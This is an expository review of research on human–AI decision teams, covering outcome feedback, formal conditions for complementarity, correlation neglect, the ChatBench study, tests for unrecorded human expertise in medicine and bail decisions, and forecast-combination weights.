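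Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that AI explanations have helped less than hoped because participants had no chance to learn from them. An explanation may show which features an AI relied on, but a person who never finds out the right answers cannot learn which explanations accompany mistakes. They found that only 10 of the 74 studies in the 2024 analysis gave participants outcome feedback.

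Their reanalysis estimates the complementarity effect with and without feedback. The intervals in this table are Bayesian credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right.

| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

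Among teams that received explanations, the estimated difference between those with and without feedback was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. The estimate of 0.30 comes from only 24 results, and its interval includes both a useful gain and a small loss. The evidence that explanations without feedback are associated with losses is stronger, because it comes from 148 results and the whole interval is below zero.

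No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so the experiments that provided it may have succeeded for other reasons. For example, the three tasks by Bansal and colleagues had both feedback and explanations, but their AIs were also about as accurate as the participants, which itself favors complementarity. Berger and colleagues tried to account for such differences by adding other features to their model one at a time, including whether the human or the AI was better alone. The direction of the effect stayed the same in all 12 versions. With so few studies, though, such adjustments cannot replace an experiment that gives feedback to a random half of the participants.

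The positive estimate also seems to conflict with Arkes and colleagues' finding that feedback led people to use a good rule less. Both findings may hold if feedback helps only when something about a case signals that a failure is likely. In case-by-case data from three studies, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when informative signals were available.

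When the reanalysis appeared in *PNAS*, the research team suggested that chatbots might make it easier to give people personalized explanations and feedback, according to idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026). How well the findings apply to chatbots is still an open question.

### Short sessions and rare errors

According to Berger and colleagues, all 370 results in the 2024 analysis came from laboratory or online settings, and none from routine work. The typical participant judged 30 cases in a single session with no practice beforehand. The pooled averages are therefore weak evidence about long-term use. A doctor who uses the same system for a year has far more opportunity to learn its weaknesses, and also more to grow careless.

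Short sessions also make it hard to study rare errors. In *Nature Human Behaviour*'s *Peer Review Information*, a referee of the 2024 analysis objected that average performance misses the main reason for keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions. An AI may be more accurate than a person on average but occasionally make an extremely serious mistake, such as one that cripples a software system. If an AI makes such a mistake once in 1,000 cases, the mistake will appear in only about 3% of 30-case sessions, so these experiments could hardly measure whether people catch it. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a team with lower average accuracy could be preferable if it prevents enough serious errors, and they recommend measures that weight errors by severity.

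The woodpecker result is a reason to doubt that people actually prevent such errors. The AI was wrong on four woodpeckers out of five, and without a warning, participants still followed it too often. People have much less reason to be on guard against an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

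## Formal conditions for a team to beat both members

Experiments show that most teams fall short of the better partner, but not whether a better way of combining the same two judgments would have succeeded. Mathematical models can address that question. Suppose a hospital's cases come in several types, and the doctor and the AI each have an average loss on each type. If the team's loss on every type lies between theirs, it is a weighted average of the two, with a weight *w* on the doctor's loss and 1 − *w* on the AI's. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, use this setup to prove that complementarity is impossible if *w* is the same for every type. The team's overall loss is then

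$$L_{\text{team}} = w\,L_{\text{human}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{AI}}$$

and an average of two numbers cannot be lower than both of them.

The weight therefore has to vary between types of case. When the AI is the better partner overall, the team achieves complementarity exactly when

$$\sum_i p_i\, w_i\,(h_i - a_i) < 0$$

Here *pᵢ* is the share of cases of type *i*, *hᵢ* and *aᵢ* are the human's and the AI's losses on that type, and *wᵢ* is the weight the team gives the human. Types on which the human does better lower the sum and types on which the AI does better raise it, so the team must rely on the human mainly where the human is better.

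In an example by Donahue and colleagues, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the AI by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient, and the table shows four ways the errors on each type can produce these averages.

| Team | Doctor's loss (type 1, type 2) | AI's loss (type 1, type 2) | Weight on doctor (type 1, type 2) | Team's average loss |
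|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| B | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| C | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |
| D | 1.48, 0.02 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

Team A relies on the wrong partner for each type and does worse than either would alone. Team B relies on the right one but still gives the weaker partner some weight, and the partners' strengths differ too little to make up for this. Team C uses the same weights as team B but beats both partners because their strengths differ more. In team D, both partners find type 1 harder, so their losses are positively correlated, but the team still beats both.

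Complementarity is also impossible if one partner is at least as good as the other on every type. A successful team must therefore face some type on which the human is better than the AI, and on that type the team can at best match the human. In team C, the loss on type 2 rises from the doctor's 0.35 to 0.46. If the types correspond to groups of patients, the type 2 group is worse off than with the doctor alone. Donahue and colleagues describe this harm as unavoidable, but their proof shows only that some group fails to benefit, and a team could avoid harming that group by leaving it entirely to the doctor.

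All of this assumes that the team's loss lies between the partners' losses. That is reasonable when the team picks one of two answers, but not when it averages numerical estimates, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Averaging two estimates with fixed weights can therefore beat both partners, even though a fixed-weight average of their losses is never lower than the smaller loss.

### What two probabilities can guarantee

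To vary its weights well, a team needs some sign of who is likely to be right. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that the partners' stated probabilities are not enough to guarantee success, even if both partners are perfectly calibrated. They consider fixed rules that turn the two probabilities into one answer to a yes-or-no question, scored by accuracy. They call a rule reliable if it scores at least as well as the *less* accurate partner in every situation. This is a far lower standard than complementarity, yet they prove that a reliable rule must always follow the same partner, except when the other is completely certain.

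An example adapted from their proof shows what goes wrong. A person and an AI each estimate the chance that a patient is ill. The team averages the two estimates and answers "ill" if the average is above 50%.

| Patients | Truth | Person's estimate | AI's estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Healthy | 75% | 40% | 57.5% |
| 9 | Ill | 75% | 100% | 87.5% |
| 2 | Ill | 100% | 40% | 70% |

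Both partners are calibrated. Of 14 patients, the person gives 12 a 75% chance of being ill, and nine of them are. The AI gives five a 40% chance, and two of them are. Alone, the person gets 11 of the 14 patients right and the AI gets 12. The team answers "ill" every time and gets 11. If 14 more patients are added for whom the person and the AI swap roles, each partner gets 23 of 28 right (82%), while the team gets 22 (79%), less than either. The team would also get 22 by following whichever partner is more confident.

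The team could solve this problem with joint data, meaning a record of both partners' estimates and the outcome for past patients. It would learn that patients were healthy whenever one partner's estimate was 75% and the other's was 40%, and would then get all 28 right. With calibration alone, the team knows how often patients are ill when the person's estimate is 75%, but not how often they are ill when the person's estimate is 75% and the AI's is 40%.

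Independent errors can also help. In Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of jurors is more accurate than any one of them if each is right more often than not and their errors are independent. But Peng and colleagues point out that nobody can ensure that a person and an AI err independently, so they recommend collecting joint data.

The exception for certainty resembles Meehl's broken-leg case. One partner makes the decisions, and the other overrides them only when they are certainly wrong. Being 95% sure is not enough for a guarantee, because the cases where the partners disagree may be the ones where the 95%-sure partner is wrong.

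The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not imply that averaging usually fails. It also may not hold for other kinds of task. If the team reports a probability and is scored by squared error, averaging never does worse than the worse partner. Peng and colleagues leave open the case of questions with more than two answers. The theorem also does not cover a person who uses more than the two numbers. Campagner and colleagues let the final decision depend on the case itself, as when a doctor looks at the scan again after seeing the AI's answer.

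People often have some of the joint data but not all of it. A scientist can easily ask a language model to forecast hundreds of experiments and compare its forecasts with their own, but can learn whether the model is accurate only by running the experiments. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when someone in this position can use the AI's estimates and be sure of gaining from them. Their standard is augmentation, since they compare the team only with the person alone. If the errors have a bell-shaped distribution, the person can be sure of a gain when the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated and the AI's estimates have at least some known minimum covariance with the truth. If the errors may be positively correlated, the guarantee requires

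$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\text{variance of the person's errors}}{\text{variance of the person's estimates}}$$

where γ is the largest possible covariance between the two partners' errors and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. If a fifth of the variance in the person's estimates is error, γ must be less than a fifth of δ. More accurate people can therefore tolerate less shared error. Someone who knew the full joint distribution would face no such limit and could gain from any AI information that was not redundant. Byun and Wilder found positive error correlations between people and language models on forecasting and social-science questions, so the stricter condition is the relevant one there.

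### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared errors often come from shared evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. If the two use independent evidence, two flags mean 83.1%. But if the AI picks up the same features of the same X-ray as the doctor, its flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who believes the chance is 83.1% is showing correlation neglect, the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent.

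Amin and colleagues prove that, for squared error and some related measures, the benefit of AI help equals the value of the AI's new information minus a penalty for using it badly. If the penalty exceeds that value, the person would do better without the AI.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same six researchers, models yes-or-no decisions. Each case contains many cues, which are small, noisy pieces of evidence about the answer. The human and the AI each have some of these cues. A partner's capability, τ_H for the human and τ_A for the AI, is proportional to the number of cues it has. Information overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human also has.

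Each partner adds up its cues to get the log-odds, a number that is positive if the evidence favors "yes" and negative if it favors "no". For a partner with capability τ, this total averages τ in the direction of the right answer, with a standard deviation of √(2τ). The partner is right when the total falls on the correct side of zero, so its accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{2\tau}}\right) = \Phi\left(\sqrt{\tau/2}\right)$$

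where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *x*. A capability of 1 gives an accuracy of 76.0%, and a capability of 2 gives 84.1%.

The person then learns the AI's log-odds and adds them to their own, with weights *w_H* and *w_A*. The team's accuracy is Φ(*r*), where

$$r = \frac{\tau_H w_H + \tau_A w_A}{\sqrt{2\tau_H w_H^2 + 2\tau_A w_A^2 + 4\lambda\tau_A w_H w_A}}$$

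The last term under the root reflects the shared cues, whose noise affects both totals. Two traits of the person determine the weights. Awareness, α, is the fraction of the true overlap that the person perceives, from 0 to 1. Trust, β, multiplies the weight on the AI, and a value of 1 means the person does not discount the AI's evidence.

$$w_H = \frac{\tau_H - \alpha\lambda\tau_A}{\tau_H - \alpha^2\lambda^2\tau_A}, \qquad w_A = \beta\,\frac{\tau_H(1-\alpha\lambda)}{\tau_H - \alpha^2\lambda^2\tau_A}$$

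The weights are optimal when α and β are both 1. A person who ignores overlap but fully trusts the AI has α = 0 and β = 1. Both weights are then 1, so this person adds the two totals. If τ_H = 1, τ_A = 2 and λ = 0.2, *r* is 3/√7.6, or about 1.09, and the team is right 86.2% of the time. The table compares this with two other cases in which the person alone also scores 76.0%.

| AI alone | Overlap | Team, neglecting overlap | Team, optimal weights | Most accurate option under neglect |
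|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84.1% (τ_A = 2) | 0.2 | 86.2% | 86.3% | Team |
| 84.1% (τ_A = 2) | 0.4 | 83.9% | 84.5% | AI alone |
| 62.4% (τ_A = 0.2) | 0.8 | 75.4% | 76.1% | Person alone |

Kong and colleagues call these three outcomes complementarity, automation and impairment. With optimal weights, the team never does worse than either partner, and it beats both unless the AI already has all the person's cues. So in the model, any other failure to beat both comes from how the person weighs the evidence. But the optimal weights depend on both partners' capabilities and the overlap between their cues, and Peng and colleagues' rule lacks this kind of joint information.

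In the impairment case, the person goes wrong when the AI disagrees. The person has already weighed four-fifths of the weak AI's cues, and their other cues outweighed them. After seeing the AI's answer, the person counts the shared cues again and sometimes abandons a correct answer. When the two agree, double counting makes the person too confident but does not change a yes-or-no answer. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes a radiologist who takes an AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. In the model, that error would matter only if the radiologist would otherwise have looked for more evidence.

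### How strong the AI has to be

For a person who neglects overlap and fully trusts the AI, the team beats the person when τ_A is above (2λ − 1)τ_H. It beats the AI when τ_A is below

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{1+8\lambda}}{4\lambda}\,\tau_H$$

The next table converts these limits into accuracy for a person who scores 76.0% alone.

| Overlap | AI accuracy at which the team beats both |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Up to 89.9% |
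| 0.4 | Up to 83.6% |
| 0.6 | 62.4% to 80.0% |
| 0.8 | 70.8% to 77.7% |
| 1.0 | None |

When overlap is at most one half, even a very weak AI improves on the person alone. With more overlap, the AI has to reach a minimum strength before it helps. Whenever there is any overlap, a sufficiently strong AI working alone outperforms a team whose human member never learns to allow for shared evidence.

These boundaries depend on how the task is scored. In Amin and colleagues' model, which covers numerical estimates scored by squared error, high overlap can rule out complementarity no matter how strong the AI is. This happens when overlap exceeds 0.75, if the person's own evidence is as precise as what everyone knows beforehand.

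Kong and colleagues recommend withholding the AI's advice in the impairment region, but their formulas imply that showing it does little harm unless the person overtrusts the AI. A person who ignores overlap and gives the AI full trust loses at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with working alone, whatever their skill. In the case with the weak AI, overtrust at a level of 3 would lower the team's accuracy from 75.4% to 72.0%.

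Too little trust can also reduce a team's accuracy, though it protects people from a weak AI. Halving trust to 0.5 brings the team with the weak AI back to 76.0% accuracy, the same as the person alone. With the strong AI and an overlap of 0.2, it lowers the team's accuracy from 86.2% to 84.8%. The best level of trust for someone who neglects overlap therefore depends on the AI.

Making the AI stronger does not necessarily reduce overlap. If an AI improves by drawing more cues at random from a fixed pool, the expected overlap stays equal to the share of the pool that the person knows. A person who knows 40% of the cues in the pool will on average know 40% of the AI's, whether the AI has 10 cues or 1,000. The overlap can change if the AI gains access to new kinds of evidence, such as another type of scan.

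### The ChatBench test

Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a standard test of language models. Workers could chat freely with one of two language models from 2024, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Of the 643 workers Kong and colleagues count in the dataset, they used 315 who had answered questions alone before consulting the AI. They kept only cases in which the AI recommended a definite answer, which left 2,199 pairs of answers.

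AI help raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%, a gain of 21 points. The table compares the teams with the AI working alone.

| AI | AI alone | Team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | −3.3 points (*p* = 0.002) |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | +0.8 points (*p* = 0.55) |

GPT-4o falls in the automation region, while Llama is on the border between automation and complementarity. Workers treated the two AIs similarly, and the difference in how much each one helped came almost entirely from the AIs' capabilities.

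The estimated trust was 0.285 (0.246 to 0.322), so workers gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the optimal weight. They still switched to GPT-4o's answer in about 70% of disagreements, because its evidence was often strong enough to outweigh their own even at this reduced weight. Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule that used the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question to choose the answer more likely to be correct. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised the team's accuracy to 87.7%.

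The low trust estimate may reflect missing information as well as reluctance. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right in up to 50 separate attempts, but workers never saw that record. Someone who reads a single fluent answer cannot easily tell whether the AI gets that question right every time or only slightly more than half the time, and so cannot give the answer the weight that the record would justify.

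ChatBench also provides little evidence about correlation neglect, because the overlap was so small. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and by subject it ranged from about 0.20 in mathematics to roughly zero in moral reasoning. At the workers' level of trust, the model predicts impairment only when overlap exceeds 0.86. The data rule out complete neglect but cannot show how much of the overlap workers noticed. A better test would use a task such as reading X-rays, where both partners look at the same image.

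### What the model leaves out

In the model, the person learns how strongly the AI's evidence favors an answer but not what the evidence is. Seeing the cues would help more: with capabilities of 1 and 2 and an overlap of 0.4, optimal weighting of the two totals gives 84.5%, while a person who had every distinct cue would reach 85.3%. Reading the AI's reasoning may provide some of that benefit. For Llama, the simulated rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers, and Kong and colleagues suggest this is because workers could judge the reasoning behind Llama's answers.

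The model also assumes a single exchange. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) instead studies partners who combine what they know by working toward agreement. Amin and colleagues suggest future work on repeated interaction, in which people might learn how much the AI's evidence overlaps with their own. Ferrario and colleagues note that when there are more than two possible answers, a team may choose one that neither partner first proposed.

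Conversation can also change the AI's answer, because a person's questions can draw out a correct answer that the AI rarely reaches alone. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which a person reached the right answer to a question that the AI alone got right less than 10% of the time. The AI itself gave the correct answer at some point in nearly half of these conversations (49% for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama). In about 10%, it began with a wrong or unclear answer and later corrected itself.

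In more than 300 conversations, people also gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 solo attempts. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. It gave a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%, often because people had asked a related but different question or left out facts that a math problem required. Some of a team's losses therefore occur before the person has any advice to weigh. Together, the person's and the AI's solo accuracy on a question only partly predicted the team's accuracy on it, with a correlation of 0.55 when people answered first and 0.63 when they went straight to the AI.

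## What people know that the AI does not

A person can be less accurate than an AI and still know something that would improve its answers, as in Meehl's case of the professor with a broken leg. Hemmer and colleagues call this information asymmetry, meaning that one partner has facts the other lacks. For example, a radiologist may have talked to the patient, while the AI has only the scan. They distinguish it from capability asymmetry, in which both partners have the same facts but process them differently. A hospital can close an information gap by recording the missing facts, but it needs a better model or a better doctor to close a capability gap.

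Accuracy scores cannot reveal who knows something the AI does not, as an example simplified from *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows. A patient's risk depends on two unrelated facts. The first raises or lowers it by three points and the second by one. An AI that knows only the first fact is always off by one point. One doctor knows both facts but treats each as worth one point, so is always off by two. A second doctor knows only the first fact, also treats it as worth one point, and is off by two on average.

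The two doctors are equally accurate, and both are less accurate than the AI. But adding the first doctor's estimate to two-thirds of the AI's gives exactly the right answer every time, while using the second doctor's estimate doesn't improve on the AI's.

### The swap test

Alur and colleagues devised a test that can tell such doctors apart. They pair patients whose recorded facts are identical, then toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the doctors' decisions for the two patients. They count the errors after the swaps, then repeat the procedure many times with new tosses.

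If the doctors used only the recorded facts, trading their judgments between patients with identical records should reduce errors as often as it adds them. If trading nearly always adds errors, the doctors must have told the patients apart by something outside the record. The *p*-value is the share of repetitions with fewer errors than the original data, with ties settled at random. Skill at using the record cannot produce a low value, because no rule based on the record can distinguish two identical records.

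Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract at three hospitals' emergency rooms. Doctors had to admit each patient or send them home. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates a patient's risk from 0 to 23 using nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. Admission counted as correct if the patient later needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Sending a patient home counted as wrong if the patient died or returned and was admitted within 30 days.

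| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Bad outcomes admitted | Others sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate rule sends home 27% of the patients who go on to have a bad outcome, so accuracy is a poor guide. The fairest way to judge the doctors is to compare them with the rule that catches as many bad outcomes as they do. The doctors sent home slightly more of the patients who did not have a bad outcome than that rule would.

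The swap test exchanged the doctors' decisions within up to 1,000 pairs of patients who had identical values on all nine facts. Most swaps changed nothing, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. Swapping changed the number of errors in 44 pairs and increased it in 42 of them (*p* < 0.001). The doctors therefore knew something that the nine facts do not contain. They may have known, for example, whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score omits and the patient's file may omit too.

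By these counts, the doctors made about 40 fewer errors among 2,000 patients than if the two decisions had been assigned at random within each pair, which raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

The finding has two limits. It applies only to the nine facts, so an algorithm given the full medical file might have the information the doctors used. Admission may also affect the outcome. If two patients have the same moderate bleed, the admitted one may get a procedure while the other recovers at home, and the doctor then appears to have predicted a difference that the admission caused. Alur and colleagues think this problem is small because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, decides on the procedure. But the specialist sees only the patients the emergency doctor admitted.

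### Patients who look alike to an algorithm

Exact matches quickly run out as records grow. Even with nine facts, 2,893 of the bleeding patients formed 669 groups with identical records, most of them tiny. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore use larger groups, within which no algorithm of a chosen type can predict who will have the outcome. For a group *S*, this means that every such algorithm *f* satisfies

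$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X),\,Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha$$

where *X* is the recorded facts, *Y* the outcome and α a small tolerance. The method then predicts the outcome within each group from the expert's judgment, using a simple regression. If α is zero, the squared error is lower than that of any algorithm of the chosen type by at least four times the squared covariance between judgment and outcome. Suppose half of a group is ill, and a doctor calls half of them ill and is right 70% of the time. The covariance is 0.10, so the squared error falls by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

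Unlike the swap test, this method does not separate private information from skill. An expert may beat the algorithms within a group because the expert knows an unrecorded fact, or uses the recorded facts in a way that the chosen algorithms cannot express.

In the same paper's chest X-ray experiment, the radiologists saw only the X-rays, so anything they added came from skill rather than extra information. Eight leading algorithms and three radiologists checked 500 images for collapsed lungs, and neither group was clearly better overall. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse in 148 of the images (29.6%). Some of these patients were healthy, and the radiologists cleared between 19% and 48% of them.

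The radiologists also missed real cases. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly ruled out a collapsed lung in 18 patients but missed it in 17 others, and so was right about 107 patients, compared with 106 for the algorithms. The second radiologist was also right about 107, and the third about 97. The correct answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, which may favor human readers.

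The first radiologist's opinion is still informative. In this group, 79% of the patients the radiologist flagged had a collapsed lung, compared with 49% of those cleared.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the bleeding patients again in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. They sorted the patients into seven groups that small decision trees could not divide further, and the doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within groups. But adding those decisions to the forecasts lowered the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136 in 724 new patients, a difference that was not statistically significant.

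Alur and colleagues also looked for policies that consult doctors selectively. One left a single group of patients to the doctors and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of patients with bad outcomes and 53.6% of the others, compared with 99.7% and 77.0% for the doctors. This falls short of clinical guidelines, which call for catching at least 99% of bad outcomes. Most of the gain in efficiency also seems to come from the score, since admitting everyone who scores above 2, without consulting a doctor, catches 97% of bad outcomes and admits 57% of the others. The best policies probably benefited from luck too, because they were chosen from 2,187 policies compared on the same patients used to report the results.

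### Judges and noise

Evidence from bail hearings is less favorable to human insight. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares New York City judges with an algorithm that used defendants' records to predict how the defendants would behave if released. Judges see both the record and the defendant in court. In one simulation, the algorithm's choices cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

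Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model of the judges, as Goldberg had done with psychologists. The model predicted release decisions from the record alone, so it left out whatever judges noticed in the courtroom. Releasing defendants according to the model gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. Whatever moved judges away from their usual pattern, such as a defendant's manner or their own mood, added more noise than information. This comparison measures only the net effect, so judges may still have noticed some useful things. The swap test can detect useful information even when noise outweighs it.

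Courts learn outcomes only for the defendants they release. Suppose two defendants have the same record, and a judge jails one for making a threat in court. The other goes free and behaves well. An algorithm trained on the released defendant will treat both as safe, and if it is wrong about the jailed one, nobody will find out. An algorithm can therefore look better than it is when judges act on information it lacks.

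Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by relying on two facts: some judges are more lenient than others, and cases are assigned to judges more or less at random. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known. They then had the algorithm pick the riskiest of them to jail until its jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, and compared the resulting crime rates. Matching the rates also prevents a judge who is merely stricter from looking like a better predictor.

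The swap test cannot easily replace this approach. Only pairs with different decisions can change the error count, and in bail cases every such pair includes a jailed defendant whose outcome is missing.

Judges may also use the record badly. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

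### What private information is worth

Information is valuable to a decision only if it can change it. Guo, Hullman and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, build their measure on this principle. Let *D* be the decisions someone already makes and *V* a new piece of information. The value of *V* is

$$R(D, V) - R(D)$$

where *R* is the best average payoff that an ideal decision-maker could get from the information in brackets.

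The 148 X-rays show how much this depends on the payoffs. Here *D* is the algorithms' unanimous report of a collapsed lung, and *V* is the first radiologist's opinion.

| Cost of a missed collapse | Cost of a false alarm | Total cost without radiologist | Total cost with radiologist | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 42 | 41 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 84 | 65 | 19 |

When missing a collapse is three times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal decision-maker treats everyone in the group, whatever the radiologist thinks. The same opinion is much more useful when a false alarm is the worse mistake.

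Guo and colleagues calculate this value across all cases and for a single case, such as one AI prediction about one patient. In their experiments, people improved more with an AI's help when the AI had more information that they lacked. Because these gains are measured against the person working alone, they are evidence about augmentation, not complementarity. Their earlier paper, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), suggests using the measure to design explanations, which could direct people to evidence that the AI has used and they have not.

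The measure is an upper limit, because real people may not use information as well as an ideal decision-maker would.

### How people use what they know

Hemmer and colleagues tested both kinds of asymmetry. In the first experiment, people estimated house prices with advice from an AI trained on tables of data about houses. They also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have. In the second, people and AIs classified the same images, and the researchers used two AIs, one with strengths that differed more from people's than the other's did. Both kinds of asymmetry increased the gain available from using the better partner's answer in each case. Teams achieved enough of that gain to reach complementarity in both experiments.

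Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) argue in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people tend to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100, a manager predicts 140, and the manager settles on 120. That is too low if the manager knows about a promotion that will add 40 sales and isn't in the algorithm's data, but probably too high if the 140 is only a hunch.

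In the first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's forecasts. Many gave those forecasts the same weight for every product, which raised prediction error by 20–61%. In a second experiment, telling people which facts the algorithm used cut error by 25%, even though they still couldn't see how it worked. In a third, encouraging people to start from the algorithm's forecast and adjust it only for facts the algorithm lacked cut error by 34%. These results suggest that people often need to know which facts an AI uses more than how it uses them.

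### Turning private information into input

The alternative is to give the AI the missing facts. A hospital could add the use of blood thinners to the bleeding score. Unstructured material, such as photographs, was once much harder to use. In another experiment by Alur, Raghavan and Shah, people guessed from photographs which groups had solved an escape-room puzzle. An algorithm given only 33 features of each photograph was right 72.2% of the time, against 67.3% for the best set of participants, but the participants' guesses still added information.

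Modern models can work with the photograph itself. *GenZ* (2025) describes a system for predicting the prices of 535 houses, in which GPT-5 first turned the listing photographs into text that a statistical model could use. In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, only people had the photographs, so that source of complementarity depended on the choice of AI. *ComplLLM* (2026) applies the same idea to written records by training a language model to find and explain evidence that existing decisions have not yet used. The training objective is the value of that new information.

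Someone still has to ask the patient about blood thinners before a model can use the answer, and some of what a doctor notices may never reach the file. A hospital that expands its records can check for remaining gaps by repeating the swap test with pairs of patients who also match on the new facts. If swapping the doctors' decisions within these pairs still adds errors, the doctors know something that isn't in the expanded records.

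## Combining judgments by formula or by taking advice

A hospital can combine a doctor's judgment with an AI's in two ways. In aggregation, the doctor and the AI judge the case separately, and a fixed formula merges their answers. In advice-taking, the doctor sees the AI's answer before deciding. Nearly all the systems in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis used advice-taking, so the disappointing average results are weak evidence about how well a formula could have combined the same judgments.

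Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, suggest trying both the formula and the advice on the same task. If the formula beats both the person and the AI working alone, but the advised person does not, the person is using the advice badly. If neither method beats them, the two judgments may not contain enough separate information for any team to succeed.

### When averaging helps

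Suppose a person and an AI both forecast next month's sales, and neither tends to be too high or too low. Their errors have standard deviations σ_H and σ_A and a correlation of ρ. If the team gives the person's forecast a weight of *w* and the AI's a weight of 1 − *w*, the variance of its error is

$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_H^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_A^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_A$$

Suppose σ_A is 1 and σ_H is 1.5, so the AI alone has a variance of 1 and the person alone has a variance of 2.25. With a correlation of 0.2, the equal average has a variance of (2.25 + 1 + 0.6)/4, or about 0.96, which is lower than either partner's variance. With a correlation of 0.6, its variance is (2.25 + 1 + 1.8)/4, or about 1.26, and the team would do better to use the AI alone. The average and the AI alone have equal variance at a correlation of 0.25.

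Giving the person a smaller weight can help in some of these cases. Starting from the AI alone, a small weight *w* on the person changes the variance by about 2*w*(ρσ_Hσ_A − σ_A²). A small positive weight on the person, the weaker judge, therefore reduces the variance only if the correlation ρ is below σ_A/σ_H, the ratio of the two spreads, which is 0.67 here. A more accurate AI lowers this limit.

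Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for a pair of forecasts in 1969, and Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, give the general formula. For two judges, the best weight on the person is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_A^2-\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_A}{\sigma_H^2+\sigma_A^2-2\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_A}$$

| Error correlation | Variance, equal average | Best weight on person | Variance, best weights |
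|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 1.26 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 1.41 | −0.24 | 0.95 |

The weight in the last row is negative because, at that correlation, the person tends to make the same error as the AI, only larger. If the person's forecast is above the AI's, the truth is probably below both. Few organizations would trust a rule that moves the forecast away from their expert's opinion, so in practice the person has nothing to add at that correlation.

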